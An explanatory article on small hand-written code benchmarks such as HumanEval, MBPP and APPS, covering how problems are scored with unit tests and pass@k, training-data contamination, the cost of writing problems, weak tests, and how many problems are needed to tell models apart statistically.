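# Small hand-written code benchmarks and the contamination of training data

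## What is a hand-written code benchmark, and how is a model scored on it?

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare how well language models write programs. The best known is HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that OpenAI staff wrote by hand and released in 2021. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it together with Codex, a language model for code. Developers still use HumanEval to compare open models, as in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026).

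HumanEval has 164 problems, too few to give a precise score. The problems are also public online, so a model may have been trained on them. Benchmarks modelled on HumanEval share both weaknesses. How much either matters depends on what a problem consists of and how answers are scored.

A language model learns by predicting text. Developers feed it a very large amount of writing and adjust it step by step so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next. The same procedure works on program code, which is also text. To make Codex, Chen and colleagues took models of the GPT-3 family, which had already learned from general text, and trained them further on Python files from GitHub, a website where many programmers store and share their projects. They collected the files in May 2020 from 54 million public repositories (project folders), then removed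 files that looked machine-generated or had extremely long lines, which left 159 gigabytes.

A model's training data is everything it learns from. It includes the data used in pretraining, the first and largest stage, and in post-training, when developers train the model further on instructions, worked examples and rewards.

In public code, a function's first line, and often a short description, come before its body. A model trained on such code therefore tends to write a working body when given only the opening. Each HumanEval problem relies on this by giving the model the beginning of a function to complete.

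### One problem and its tests

Problem 42 in the dataset OpenAI published is among the easiest. The model receives only a function signature, a one-line description and two examples, in that order. The signature, `def incr_list(l: list):`, names the function and its input. The description is "Return list with elements incremented by 1", and in the first example `[1, 2, 3]` becomes `[2, 3, 4]`.

The model is not shown the rest of the problem, which consists of a reference solution and three unit tests. The reference solution is a correct program supplied by the problem's author, `return [(e + 1) for e in l]`, which adds 1 to each element of the list and returns the result. Each unit test is a short program that runs a solution on a given input and checks the output. The first test expects an empty list for an empty list, the second expects `[4, 3, 2]` for `[3, 2, 1]`, and the third uses a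 list of nine numbers, including 0 and 123. A program gets credit for the problem only if it passes all three tests.

The other 163 problems follow the same format. They cover strings, lists, elementary algorithms and simple mathematics, and Chen and colleagues compare some of them to easy software interview questions. Problems have 7.7 tests on average, but the number varies widely. For example, the problem on removing duplicates from a list and sorting it has one test, and the problem on recognising prime numbers has thirteen.

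The hand-written problems are also uneven in quality. Some of the test lists contain the line `assert True`, which no program can fail. In problem 47, on finding the median, one example in the description gives 15.0 for a list whose median is 8.0. The unit test for the same list uses the correct value, so a program that matched the example would fail.

### Why run the program instead of comparing the text?

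Before HumanEval, researchers mostly graded generated code by its resemblance to the reference solution. They looked for an exact match or computed a similarity score such as BLEU, a machine translation metric that counts the short word sequences two texts share. But many different programs can do the same thing. Codex's answer to problem 42 was `[i + 1 for i in l]`, which differs from the reference in its variable name and brackets but is just as correct. Changing the plus sign in the reference to a minus would leave the text almost identical, but the program would be wrong on every list except the empty one.

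Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for Codex's answers and plotted the scores of correct and incorrect answers separately for four randomly chosen problems. The two distributions overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. They concluded that a better BLEU score may not mean more working programs. They also pointed out that human programmers judge code by running tests on it, and that some write the tests before the program.

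A test catches errors that are easy to miss when a faulty program resembles a correct one. Problem 121 is to add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. Python counts positions from 0, so for a list of five 3s the answer is 9, from positions 0, 2 and 4. *Debug like a Human* (2024), a paper on automatic debugging, works through a faulty program for this problem that checks for even numbers instead of odd ones. The program looks plausible, but it returns 0 for the five 3s and fails the test.

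A program can pass the tests and still be wrong. None of the three tests for problem 42 contains a negative number, so a program that mishandled negative numbers would be scored as correct. HumanEval+, a stricter version of the benchmark, keeps the 164 problems and adds about 764 automatically generated tests to each, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). The extra tests substantially cut the number of wrong programs that pass.

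Running code from an unknown source is also risky, since it may delete files or do worse. Chen and colleagues ran Codex's programs in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the computer and from the network. OpenAI's public scoring program, *human eval*, comes with the line that executes the generated code switched off, so that users read a warning before turning it on. The program records each answer as "passed", "timed out" or "failed", and only "passed" counts as a success.

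Small choices in the testing procedure can change a score. The EngGPT2 comparison found that several models wrote code that worked except for stray characters Python could not read. Its evaluators removed the characters before running the tests; otherwise the answers would have counted as failures.

### Pass@k

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different programs on different tries. The model therefore has some probability p of solving a given problem in a single try. Chen and colleagues estimated p for the largest Codex model, which has 12 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Their estimates were 0.9 for problem 42, 0.17 for problem 121 and 0.005 for a problem on decoding a scrambled string.

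The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs generated for a problem passes all its unit tests, averaged over the problems. If each program for a problem passes with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With k = 1, pass@k is the average of p over the problems. Generating ten programs instead of one raises the chance of solving problem 121 from 17% to about 84%, and generating a hundred raises the chance of solving the decoding problem from 0.5% to about 39%.

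A high pass@100 means that a model can often produce at least one correct program in 100 attempts, which is of limited use to someone who has no tests to identify it. Chen and colleagues generated 100 programs per problem with Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training. At least one program was correct for 77.5% of the problems, but when they picked the program to which the model had given the highest average probability, it was correct for 44.5%.

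Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators have to estimate pass@k from a batch of programs. They could generate k programs and note whether any of them passes. That is right on average but very noisy. Chen and colleagues generate a larger number n for each problem (200 in their paper), count the number c that pass, and compute

pass@k = average over problems of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose all k from the failures. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k that contain no correct program.

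Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem, three of them pass, and the evaluator wants pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten programs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. The shortcut of using the observed success rate, 0.3, as the true success rate p gives a lower figure, 1 − 0.7^5, or 0.832.

The two numbers differ because the shortcut corresponds to drawing five programs from the pool of ten and putting each one back before the next draw. The chance of a failure stays at 7/10, so the chance of five failures in a row is (7/10)^5, about 0.168. The formula corresponds to drawing without putting programs back. Each failure drawn leaves fewer in the pool, so the chance of five in a row is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6, about 0.083.

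The formula's answer of 0.917 is better, even though the shortcut would be exactly right for this batch if the model's true p were 0.3. The evaluator does not know p, and an estimator has to be right on average over all the batches the model might have produced. If p is 0.3, the true pass@5 is 0.832, but a batch of ten will sometimes contain one correct program and sometimes five. Averaged over all such batches, the formula gives 0.832, while the shortcut gives 0.760. The shortcut's average is too low because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p grows, so an unlucky batch lowers the estimate more than an equally lucky batch raises it. The formula avoids this because any five of ten independent tries are themselves five independent tries. Each group of five fails completely with probability (1 − p)^5, so on average that share of the 252 possible groups fails completely.

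Statisticians call such an estimator unbiased. The shortcut's bias would distort comparisons because it shrinks as n grows, so a team that generated more programs per problem would report a higher score for the same model. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remains even when n is more than five times k. When n is smaller than k, no unbiased estimate exists, and OpenAI's scoring program leaves the figure out.

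Some published scores come from other procedures. For pass@1, some evaluators, including those in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, have the model choose the most probable token at every step, which gives one repeatable program per problem. Others report "avg@8", the success rate averaged over eight tries, which estimates the same quantity as pass@1 with n = 8.

In 2021 the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100 (72.3% in the paper's table of results), while GPT-3 solved none. *DiffGate* (Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 80.0% averaged over eight tries and 90.2% on pass@8 on the stricter HumanEval+.

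### Contamination and held-out sets

This scoring assumes that the model works out its answer during the test. Suppose a programmer copies problem 42 and its reference solution into a public repository, and a developer later includes that repository, along with millions of others, in a new model's training data. The data now contains the opening of `incr_list` followed by the correct solution, so the model may reproduce that solution from memory when tested. The program would pass, and the pass rate would not distinguish it from one the model had worked out.

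Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's problems or solutions, copied or reworded, in training data. Leakage is how they get there. Some writers use "leakage" more broadly. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) uses it for any flaw in a test that gives a model information it should not have, with contamination as one special form.

Training on similar problems is different from training on the benchmark's own problems. A model that has read thousands of programs that add a tax to each price in a list, or a day to each date, should be good at problem 42, and a benchmark is meant to measure that kind of skill. Chen and colleagues collected about 10,000 problems from programming contest and interview preparation websites and about 40,000 from open-source projects, put them into HumanEval's format, and trained Codex on them to produce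 Codex-S. This training raised the share of HumanEval problems solved with one sample from 28.8% to 37.7%. If the training set had included HumanEval's 164 problems, the new score would have been a poor measure of how the model does on problems it has not seen.

Some HumanEval problems are standard textbook exercises, such as functions for the greatest common divisor, prime numbers and the Fibonacci sequence. Chen and colleagues say that they did not copy the problems programmatically from existing sources, but add that this does not guarantee novelty. A model can recall a Fibonacci function that was public long before the benchmark, which affects its score in much the same way as having read the benchmark's own solution.

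Developers guard against contamination with a held-out set, which is a set of problems that they keep out of a model's training data and often don't publish. According to *C²LEVA* (2024), evaluators can get one by switching to test problems the model has not seen, or developers can keep the existing problems out of the training data. OpenAI labels all 164 HumanEval problems as test data, but anyone can still train on them. Whether a set is held out also depends on the model. HumanEval was unpublished when OpenAI tested Codex on it, but a developer who gathers public code today has to filter the problems out to keep them held out for a new model.

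## Why are the problems written by hand, and why are there so few?

OpenAI wrote new problems for HumanEval because Codex's training data might already have contained solutions to existing ones. Codex was trained on a large share of GitHub, where programmers post their answers to exercises from many sources. For example, Chen and colleagues report that more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. Those problems form part of APPS, a much larger benchmark released earlier in 2021. A high score on APPS could therefore have come partly from memorized solutions.

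The alternative to writing new problems is to use public ones and remove them from the training data. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, did this when they trained a version of GPT-2 on GitHub code. They dropped repositories whose keywords suggested common programming exercises, and code whose function signatures matched the starter code of many APPS problems. But they also tested GPT-Neo, which another group had trained on GitHub code without this filtering. Benchmark makers can only clean data that they control, whereas a new problem cannot be in the training data of any model trained before the problem was published.

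That holds only if the problem really is new, which HumanEval's Fibonacci exercise, for example, was not.

### Three benchmarks from 2021

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues at Google, 2021) introduced a third benchmark in the same year, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP). The three benchmarks differ in size largely because their makers got the problems in different ways.

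| | HumanEval | MBPP | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 164 | 974 | 10,000 |
| Problems for testing | 164 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Source | OpenAI staff | Google's crowdworkers | Programming websites |
| Tests per problem | 7.7 on average | 3 | 21.2 on average (test half) |

Most of the material for APPS already existed on Codewars, AtCoder, Kattis and Codeforces, which had the problems, the tests and many thousands of solutions by human programmers. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote software to extract the text, removed duplicates and problems that depended on pictures, and had several student authors refine the result over six months. APPS has about 60 times as many problems as HumanEval.

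Austin and colleagues suspected that models did badly on contest problems because the wording obscures the underlying algorithm, so they wanted simpler problems. For each problem, they asked crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of Python to write a short description, a function that solves it and three tests. Of the 974 problems, they used 500 for testing, 374 for further training and 10 as examples in the prompt, and kept the rest for validation.

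Writing problems this way was cheaper than hiring experts, but it left more faults. One description asked for a function "to count the number of squares in a rectangle". A 3 by 2 rectangle contains 6 unit squares, but 8 squares if larger ones count too. Austin and colleagues found so many faults like this that they inspected, edited and pruned part of the set by hand, which gave them 426 verified problems. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, their model's score rose from 63% to 79% after the editing, because poor descriptions and tests had caused many of its earlier failures.

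The crowdworkers were also allowed to consult the internet. Dai, Lu and colleagues (2024) later reported in *MHPP* that many MBPP problems appear on public websites such as GeeksforGeeks, and that a leakage detection tool flagged 65.4% of the test problems. They suspect this is because the crowdworkers could use internet references. Austin and colleagues had checked their own model's pretraining data and found little overlap with MBPP's solutions. The two findings are compatible, since a problem can be on the web without being in a particular model's training data. But MBPP shows that hand-written problems are not necessarily original.

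### Hand-written benchmarks of 2026

Makers of new benchmarks still give contamination as a reason for writing their own problems, usually alongside others. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 tasks written by engineers from the freelance network Toptal, each requiring a change to a large existing program. Many benchmarks of this type reuse changes that programmers have already published, along with the tests that came with them. Vrdoljak and colleagues object that models have probably trained on the published changes, and that the tests can reject a different change that works just as well, because they were meant to confirm one particular change. Their rules forbid basing a task on a bug that someone has already fixed in public.

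*VeriContest* (2026) uses hand-writing more for quality than for novelty. It takes its problems from Codeforces and from LeetCode, an interview practice website. Its makers wrote a formal specification, a program and a machine-checkable proof by hand for 91 of them. A semi-automated process with human review then brought the total to 1,006.

Hand-written benchmarks can also be large. In *AlgBench*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) report writing more than 3,000 original problems with the help of experienced programming contestants. They wrote new problems because those on public websites may be in training data, and because those problems often require several algorithms at once, so a failure does not show which one the model lacks. Each AlgBench problem needs exactly one of 27 algorithms.

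Two features of AlgBench probably made it practical to write this many problems. An answer counts as correct if it matches the reference answer, so the problems do not need their own unit tests. Most of the algorithms also have 120 or 150 problems each, and an expert who has written ten problems on one algorithm should find the eleventh easier. HumanEval, by contrast, needed tests, and its problems cover many unrelated topics.

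### What one problem costs

A good problem needs an original idea, an unambiguous description, a correct solution and tests that catch wrong programs. Someone other than the author then has to check all of this, so even a small set takes a lot of work. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) describes the process for LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems), a set of 161 problems from the AI company Cohere.

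All of Cohere's annotators had competitive programming experience. They could invent a problem from scratch or take inspiration from a textbook that was not freely available online, but they could not copy an exercise from the web or from a language model. They had to name their sources, and Cohere checked that the problem did not match those sources. Each problem also had to be too hard for a strong internal Cohere model, which ruled out most of the simple exercises that fill HumanEval. One accepted problem asks for a simulation that estimates how many cards one must draw from a deck before their sum reaches a given value.

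Each problem came with a solution and tests (a median of four). Reviewers searched the web to check that the problem was not easy to find, then judged whether it was original, hard and unambiguous. About a third of the proposals failed, so the final 161 problems would have come from roughly 240 proposals. Matton and colleagues then reviewed every remaining problem and solution themselves.

Dai and colleagues followed a similar procedure for MHPP (Mostly Hard Python Problems), a set of 210 problems. Their twelve annotators all had a master's degree or a doctorate in computer science. The rules prohibited copying, but web searches and a contamination detector turned up six problems that the annotators had to replace.

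Clear descriptions seem especially hard to write. When Dai and colleagues examined the errors of strong models on MBPP, they traced about 19% of them to the benchmark itself, more than half of these to unclear descriptions. *AutoCodeBench* (2025), whose problems a language model generated, reports that incomplete descriptions were the most common fault there too. For example, a description might omit the name of a function that the test calls. It also reports similar faults in BigCodeBench, which people annotated by hand.

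Few makers publish how long this work takes. The clearest figure comes from *ClassEval* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2023), whose 100 problems took about 500 person-hours, or five hours each. Each problem asks for a class (a group of functions that share data), such as a simulated vending machine. The reference solutions average 46 lines, about four times as long as HumanEval's, and the problems average 33 tests each. The annotators of *CoreCodeBench* (2025) completed about one task an hour, but they worked with code from existing repositories and did not have to invent anything.

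Review is quicker, but it still takes many hours. In *UniCode* (2025), experienced contest programmers spent 10 to 20 minutes on each of 113 machine-generated problems, more than 30 hours in all. In *The Fault in our Stars*, Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024) needed about 650 person-hours to look for faults in the wording and formatting of 3,566 problem descriptions from nine benchmarks, or about 11 minutes per description. This does not include checking the solutions or the tests.

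At one problem an hour, one person would need about four working weeks to write 164 problems and about five years to write 10,000. At ClassEval's rate, 10,000 would take about 25 years. Matton and colleagues say that a single high-quality example of a programming request and its answer can cost dozens of dollars or more, though they mean such data in general, not LBPP in particular.

### Were HumanEval's tests good enough?

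Even carefully written tests can miss mistakes. Problem 58 in HumanEval asks for the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT wrote a program that sorted the common elements and then converted them into a Python set, which does not preserve order. The program passed every HumanEval test for the problem. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, exposed the mistake with a new test in which both lists are `[6, 8, 1]`.

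They found that test automatically with EvalPlus, a system they built to make HumanEval+. For each problem, ChatGPT reads the reference solution and some of the existing tests and proposes about 30 new inputs. A simpler program then makes about a thousand variations of them, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. EvalPlus runs the reference solution on every input to get the expected output, then compares it with the output of the program being tested.

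GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% on HumanEval to 76.2% on HumanEval+ because 20 of the 145 programs that passed the original tests failed the new ones. ChatGPT's score fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. The paper's summary gives reductions of "up to 19.3–28.9%", which are relative to the original score, not percentage points. The larger figure is for pass@100.

The ranking of some models also changed. WizardCoder-CodeLlama, an open model, tied with ChatGPT on HumanEval but solved two more of the 164 problems on HumanEval+, scoring 64.6%. A lead that small is weak evidence that WizardCoder-CodeLlama is better. Phind-CodeLlama, another open model, went from three problems behind ChatGPT to six ahead.

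An automatic test is only as good as the reference solution that supplies the expected output. Liu and colleagues therefore checked HumanEval's reference solutions and found defects in 18 of them, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. The solution to problem 124, which checks whether a date is valid, lacks a pair of brackets, so it rejects the 31st of every month. None of the original tests contained a date that would have revealed the error.

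Some of the programs that failed may have followed a reasonable reading of a vague description. Liu and colleagues tried to limit this by stating which inputs are allowed for 83 of the problems and discarding tests that used other inputs.

The original tests' choice of inputs was a bigger weakness than their number. Liu and colleagues also made a reduced version of HumanEval+ with 16 tests per problem. They chose tests that together caught other models' wrong programs, exercised the same parts of the reference solution as the full set and detected the same deliberately planted errors. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on this version, close to its 76.2% on the full set. The original authors could have written 16 tests per problem, but in 2021 they did not have a large collection of wrong programs to learn from when deciding what to test.

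Collecting tests from websites does not solve the problem either. Some APPS problems have only two tests, and some of these accept only "YES" or "NO", so a program can pass by luck. Hendrycks and colleagues checked 12 such problems that GPT-Neo had apparently solved and found 8 of the programs were wrong.

### Did anyone keep a benchmark small on purpose?

Du and colleagues are the most explicit about how manual effort limits a benchmark's size. They wrote ClassEval entirely by hand so that models would not have seen the problems, and they say they stopped at 100 because of the effort this took. *ClassEval-Pro* (2026), a successor, makes the same point about earlier benchmarks of this type and uses an automated process instead. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026) also treats the cost of expert work as a limit on benchmark size.

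The reason HumanEval has so few problems is less certain. Chen and colleagues explain why they wrote the problems by hand, but when they introduce the set they don't say why they stopped at 164. Money alone is an unlikely reason. At an assumed 50 dollars each, 164 problems would cost about 8,000 dollars and 1,000 would cost 50,000, which OpenAI could have paid. It may have been harder to find enough time from people who could write and check good problems.

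Some benchmark makers deliberately chose a small number of problems for other reasons. *YABLoCo* (2025), which uses functions from existing C and C++ projects, is limited to 215 functions because running all the tests for one model already takes 10 to 15 hours on an ordinary processor. MHPP has 210 problems because its design calls for 30 in each of seven categories. Matton and colleagues made LBPP similar in format to HumanEval and MBPP so that it could serve as a drop-in replacement. Vrdoljak and colleagues selected their final 100 tasks for difficulty. Of the 39 engineers who worked on tasks, only 17 had any in the final set after review and selection.

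None of these makers says they kept a benchmark small because a few problems are easier to hide. OpenAI, Google and Cohere published their sets in full, and Matton and colleagues did so knowing that they could not then control future leakage. Makers who want secrecy withhold material, which they could do with a set of any size. Dai and colleagues keep MHPP's tests and solutions on their own system and return only a score, while Vrdoljak and colleagues publish only 24 of their 100 tasks.

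A small benchmark may spread more easily once it is public. Matton and colleagues argue that people copy sets like HumanEval into other repositories partly because the files are small and portable. Vrdoljak and colleagues list the small size of their own benchmark as a limitation. They warn against reading much into differences of less than about 5 points between models ranked next to each other, and they plan to add more tasks.

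## How small a difference between models can 164 problems detect?

If one model solves 90 of HumanEval's 164 problems and another solves 82, the gap is 4.9 percentage points, since each problem is worth 0.61 points. The second model might have scored higher on another 164 problems of the same kind, or if both models had answered the same problems again. When models score near 50% and write one program per problem, their scores usually have to differ by about 8 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A reader who knows only their average scores needs a gap of about 11 points.

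### The standard error of one score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's problems as a random sample from an endless supply of similar problems. A model's true score is the share of that supply it would solve, and the standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the true score.

To derive it, count a solved problem as 1 and a failed one as 0, and call the true score p. A randomly drawn problem gives 1 with probability p. The variance of the result, which is its average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², or simply p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root:

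standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For HumanEval, the standard error is 3.9 points at a score of 50% and 2.3 points at 90%. A measured score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true score about 95% of the time, so a measured score of 50% is compatible with a true score from about 42% to 58%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many problems, or 656.

The formula assumes that the problems were drawn at random from an endless supply, but OpenAI's staff wrote them. Someone who cared only about these 164 problems could ignore the error that comes from the choice of problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions. But people who use HumanEval usually want to know how a model will do on other problems. The formula also assumes that the problems are independent, which rewritten versions of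 one problem are not. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found that scores on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates, compared with 2.7 points when they came from 100.

### Data noise and prediction noise

The standard error has two parts. Data noise comes from which problems are in the benchmark, since some are harder than others. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same problem on different tries. For example, Codex had a 17% chance of solving problem 121, so a single try at that problem is weak evidence of its ability.

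If p_i is the model's chance of solving problem i, the total variance splits exactly in two:

p(1 − p) = variance of the p_i + average of p_i(1 − p_i)

The first term is the data variance and the second is the prediction variance. In Miller's example, the p_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. They add up to 1/4, the value of p(1 − p) at a score of 50%.

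Evaluators can reduce prediction noise by averaging K answers to each problem, which divides the prediction variance by K. In Miller's case, two answers per problem cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. HumanEval's standard error would fall from 3.9 points with one answer to 2.5 with ten, but no number of answers would bring it below 2.3, because the remaining error is data noise, which only more problems can reduce.

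Miller advises against trying to reduce noise by turning off the model's randomness, which evaluators do by having it choose the most probable token at every step. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. If it always gives its more probable answer, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below becomes 0. The prediction variance disappears, but the data variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance stays the same, and averaging repeated answers to each question can no longer reduce it.

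Some researchers run a benchmark several times and report only how much the score varied between runs. Wang objects that this leaves out data noise. By that measure, a model that always gave the same answers would have an error of zero, even on a benchmark of ten problems.

### Comparing two models

An unpaired comparison uses only the two models' average scores. The variances of the two scores add, so if both models are near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 3.9, or 5.5 points. Researchers usually call a difference significant if two equally good models would show one at least that large less than 5% of the time (a p-value below 0.05). The difference must therefore be at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 11 points.

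A paired comparison looks at the two models' results problem by problem. Wang compares the unpaired case to one student taking this year's exam and another taking last year's, where the second may have done better because the exam was easier. If both take the same exam, that explanation is gone. In the formula for the variance of the difference, this appears as a covariance term, which measures how far the models succeed and fail on the same problems:

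Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Wang gives these approximate figures for typical pairs of models on HumanEval, at a score of 50%:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
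| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging work much better together than separately, because each leaves most of the noise that the other removes. Pairing cancels most of the data noise, since the same problems tend to be hard for different models, and averaging removes the prediction noise.

The figure in the last row requires many answers per problem and the problem-level results of both models. Readers of a technical report often have only the average scores, so they must use the unpaired figure. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models is unusual in giving error margins. Wang notes that these margins are around 7 points for HumanEval, so two models would have to differ by about 10 points for the difference to be detectable, and many of the differences in the report are smaller.

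### The sign test

When each model gives one answer per problem, a paired comparison can be done by hand with the sign test. The test uses only the problems on which the models disagree, because those that both solve or both fail do not show which model is better. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss.

Suppose two models disagree on 10 of the 164 problems, and the first solves 8 of those 10. Its lead is 6 problems, or 3.7 percentage points. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses, 56 have eight or more heads, which is 5.5%. Counting results that favour the other model just as strongly doubles this, so p = 0.11 and the lead is not significant. If the first model solves 9 of the 10, its lead is 8 problems, or 4.9 percentage points, and p = 0.02.

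The same lead is weaker evidence when the models disagree more often. Wang found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single model's score. Two models near 50% therefore typically disagree on about a quarter of the problems, or 41 of the 164. If the models that solved 90 and 82 problems disagreed on 40, the split would be 24 to 16 and p would be 0.27.

A lead of fewer than six problems is never significant on the exact sign test, whatever the size of the benchmark. A lead of six is significant only if the problems that just one of the models solved split 6 to 0 (p = 0.03), since a 7 to 1 split gives p = 0.07. Phind-CodeLlama's lead of six problems over ChatGPT on HumanEval+ would therefore be significant only if ChatGPT had solved none of the problems that Phind-CodeLlama failed.

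*Eval-Arena*, a website by Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), reports such comparisons for thousands of pairs of real models. For each benchmark, it gives the smallest gap that was significant and the largest gap that was not. The benchmarks include LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, and CRUXEval, in which a model predicts what a short program returns.

| Benchmark | Problems | Smallest significant gap | Largest non-significant gap |
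|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 4.9 points | 9.8 points |
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 6.7 points | 9.8 points |
| MBPP (reduced set) | 378 | 3.7 points | 5.8 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 400 | 2.5 points | 4.8 points |
| CRUXEval (outputs) | 800 | 2.6 points | 3.1 points |

On HumanEval, whether a gap between 4.9 and 9.8 points is significant depends on how often the two models disagree. A gap of 9.8 points is 16 of the 164, and it is not significant on the exact sign test if the models disagree on 60 or more problems.

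*Eval-Arena* also compares the noise with the improvement from doubling a model's size. On HumanEval, the median improvement is only 1.12 times the noise. On HumanEval+, which adds tests but no problems, it is half the noise. On MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions, it is 13 times the noise.

### How many problems would be enough?

The figures so far give the *measured* difference that counts as significant. If the *true* difference between two models equals that threshold, the measured difference will fall below it about half the time, and the benchmark will miss the improvement. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a difference that exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. A benchmark's minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference it can detect with that power.

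Miller gives a formula for the number of problems n needed to detect a true difference δ:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

The 1.96 sets the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 puts the measured difference above that threshold 80% of the time. The data variance that remains after pairing is ω². The prediction variances of the two models are σ_A² and σ_B², and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per problem. Solving for δ gives the minimum detectable effect:

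δ = 2.80 × √( (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n )

In Miller's example, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 problems when ω² = 1/9 and there is no prediction noise. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

The value of 1/9 for ω² appears to be a mistake. Miller assumes that each model's data variance is 1/12 and that the correlation between the models is 0.5. The covariance is then 1/24, and subtracting it twice from 1/12 + 1/12 leaves 1/12. Pairing therefore halves the variance in this example, whereas Miller says it reduces the variance by a third. With ω² = 1/12, the answer is about 727 problems. In February 2026, the paper's public record listed only the original November 2024 version, with no correction.

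The advice to have 1,000 problems still holds despite the mistake, because real models have prediction noise. If each model's prediction variance is 1/6, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 3,600 problems with one answer per problem, or about 1,000 with ten answers per problem.

Assuming the same variances, HumanEval's minimum detectable effect is about 14 points with one answer per problem, 7.5 points with ten, and still 6.3 points with unlimited answers.

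These figures are probably somewhat pessimistic, because they assume that the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Wang found that better models solve many problems nearly every time and fail others nearly every time, which leaves less prediction noise. Wang also observed that the paired standard error is close to that of a single score. This puts the minimum detectable effect with one answer per problem at about 11 points for models near 50%, and between 6 and 7 points for models near 90%. With averaging, Wang's standard errors of 1 to 2 points imply a minimum detectable effect of roughly 3 to 6 points.

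Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, works through a similar case. To tell apart two models that score 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.3 between their results, an evaluator needs 1,028 problems, more than six times as many as HumanEval has. Kotawala also warns about a common shortcut. Several standard calculators handle only unpaired comparisons, and a user who simply multiplies their output by one minus the correlation gets 515, half the right number. (Kotawala describes Miller's formula as unpaired too, but ω² includes the covariance, so it is a paired formula.)

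Larger benchmarks have the same problem when the gaps between models are smaller. Kotawala examined 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard and found that 11 did not reach the standard of 80% power. In one of these, the models differed by 0.46 points on a benchmark with 10,042 questions. The difference was just significant on one test (p = 0.049), but the benchmark had only about half the questions needed to detect a gap of that size reliably.

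The same problem had already appeared in language processing, where *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) found that experiments often had too little statistical power. On several tasks in GLUE, a popular set of language tests, the test sets were too small for most attempted comparisons with the best models of the time. Reporting has remained poor. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

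### Why the usual error bars fail near 100%

The usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured score to 1.96 above it. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. Close to 0% or 100%, the distribution is lopsided and the approximation becomes inaccurate.

For a model that solves 161 of the 164 HumanEval problems, or 98.2%, the formula gives a standard error of 1.05 points and an interval from 96.1% to 100.2%, although no score can exceed 100%. The interval also extends past 100% when a model solves 162 or 163 problems. When it solves all 164, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly implies that the model could never fail.

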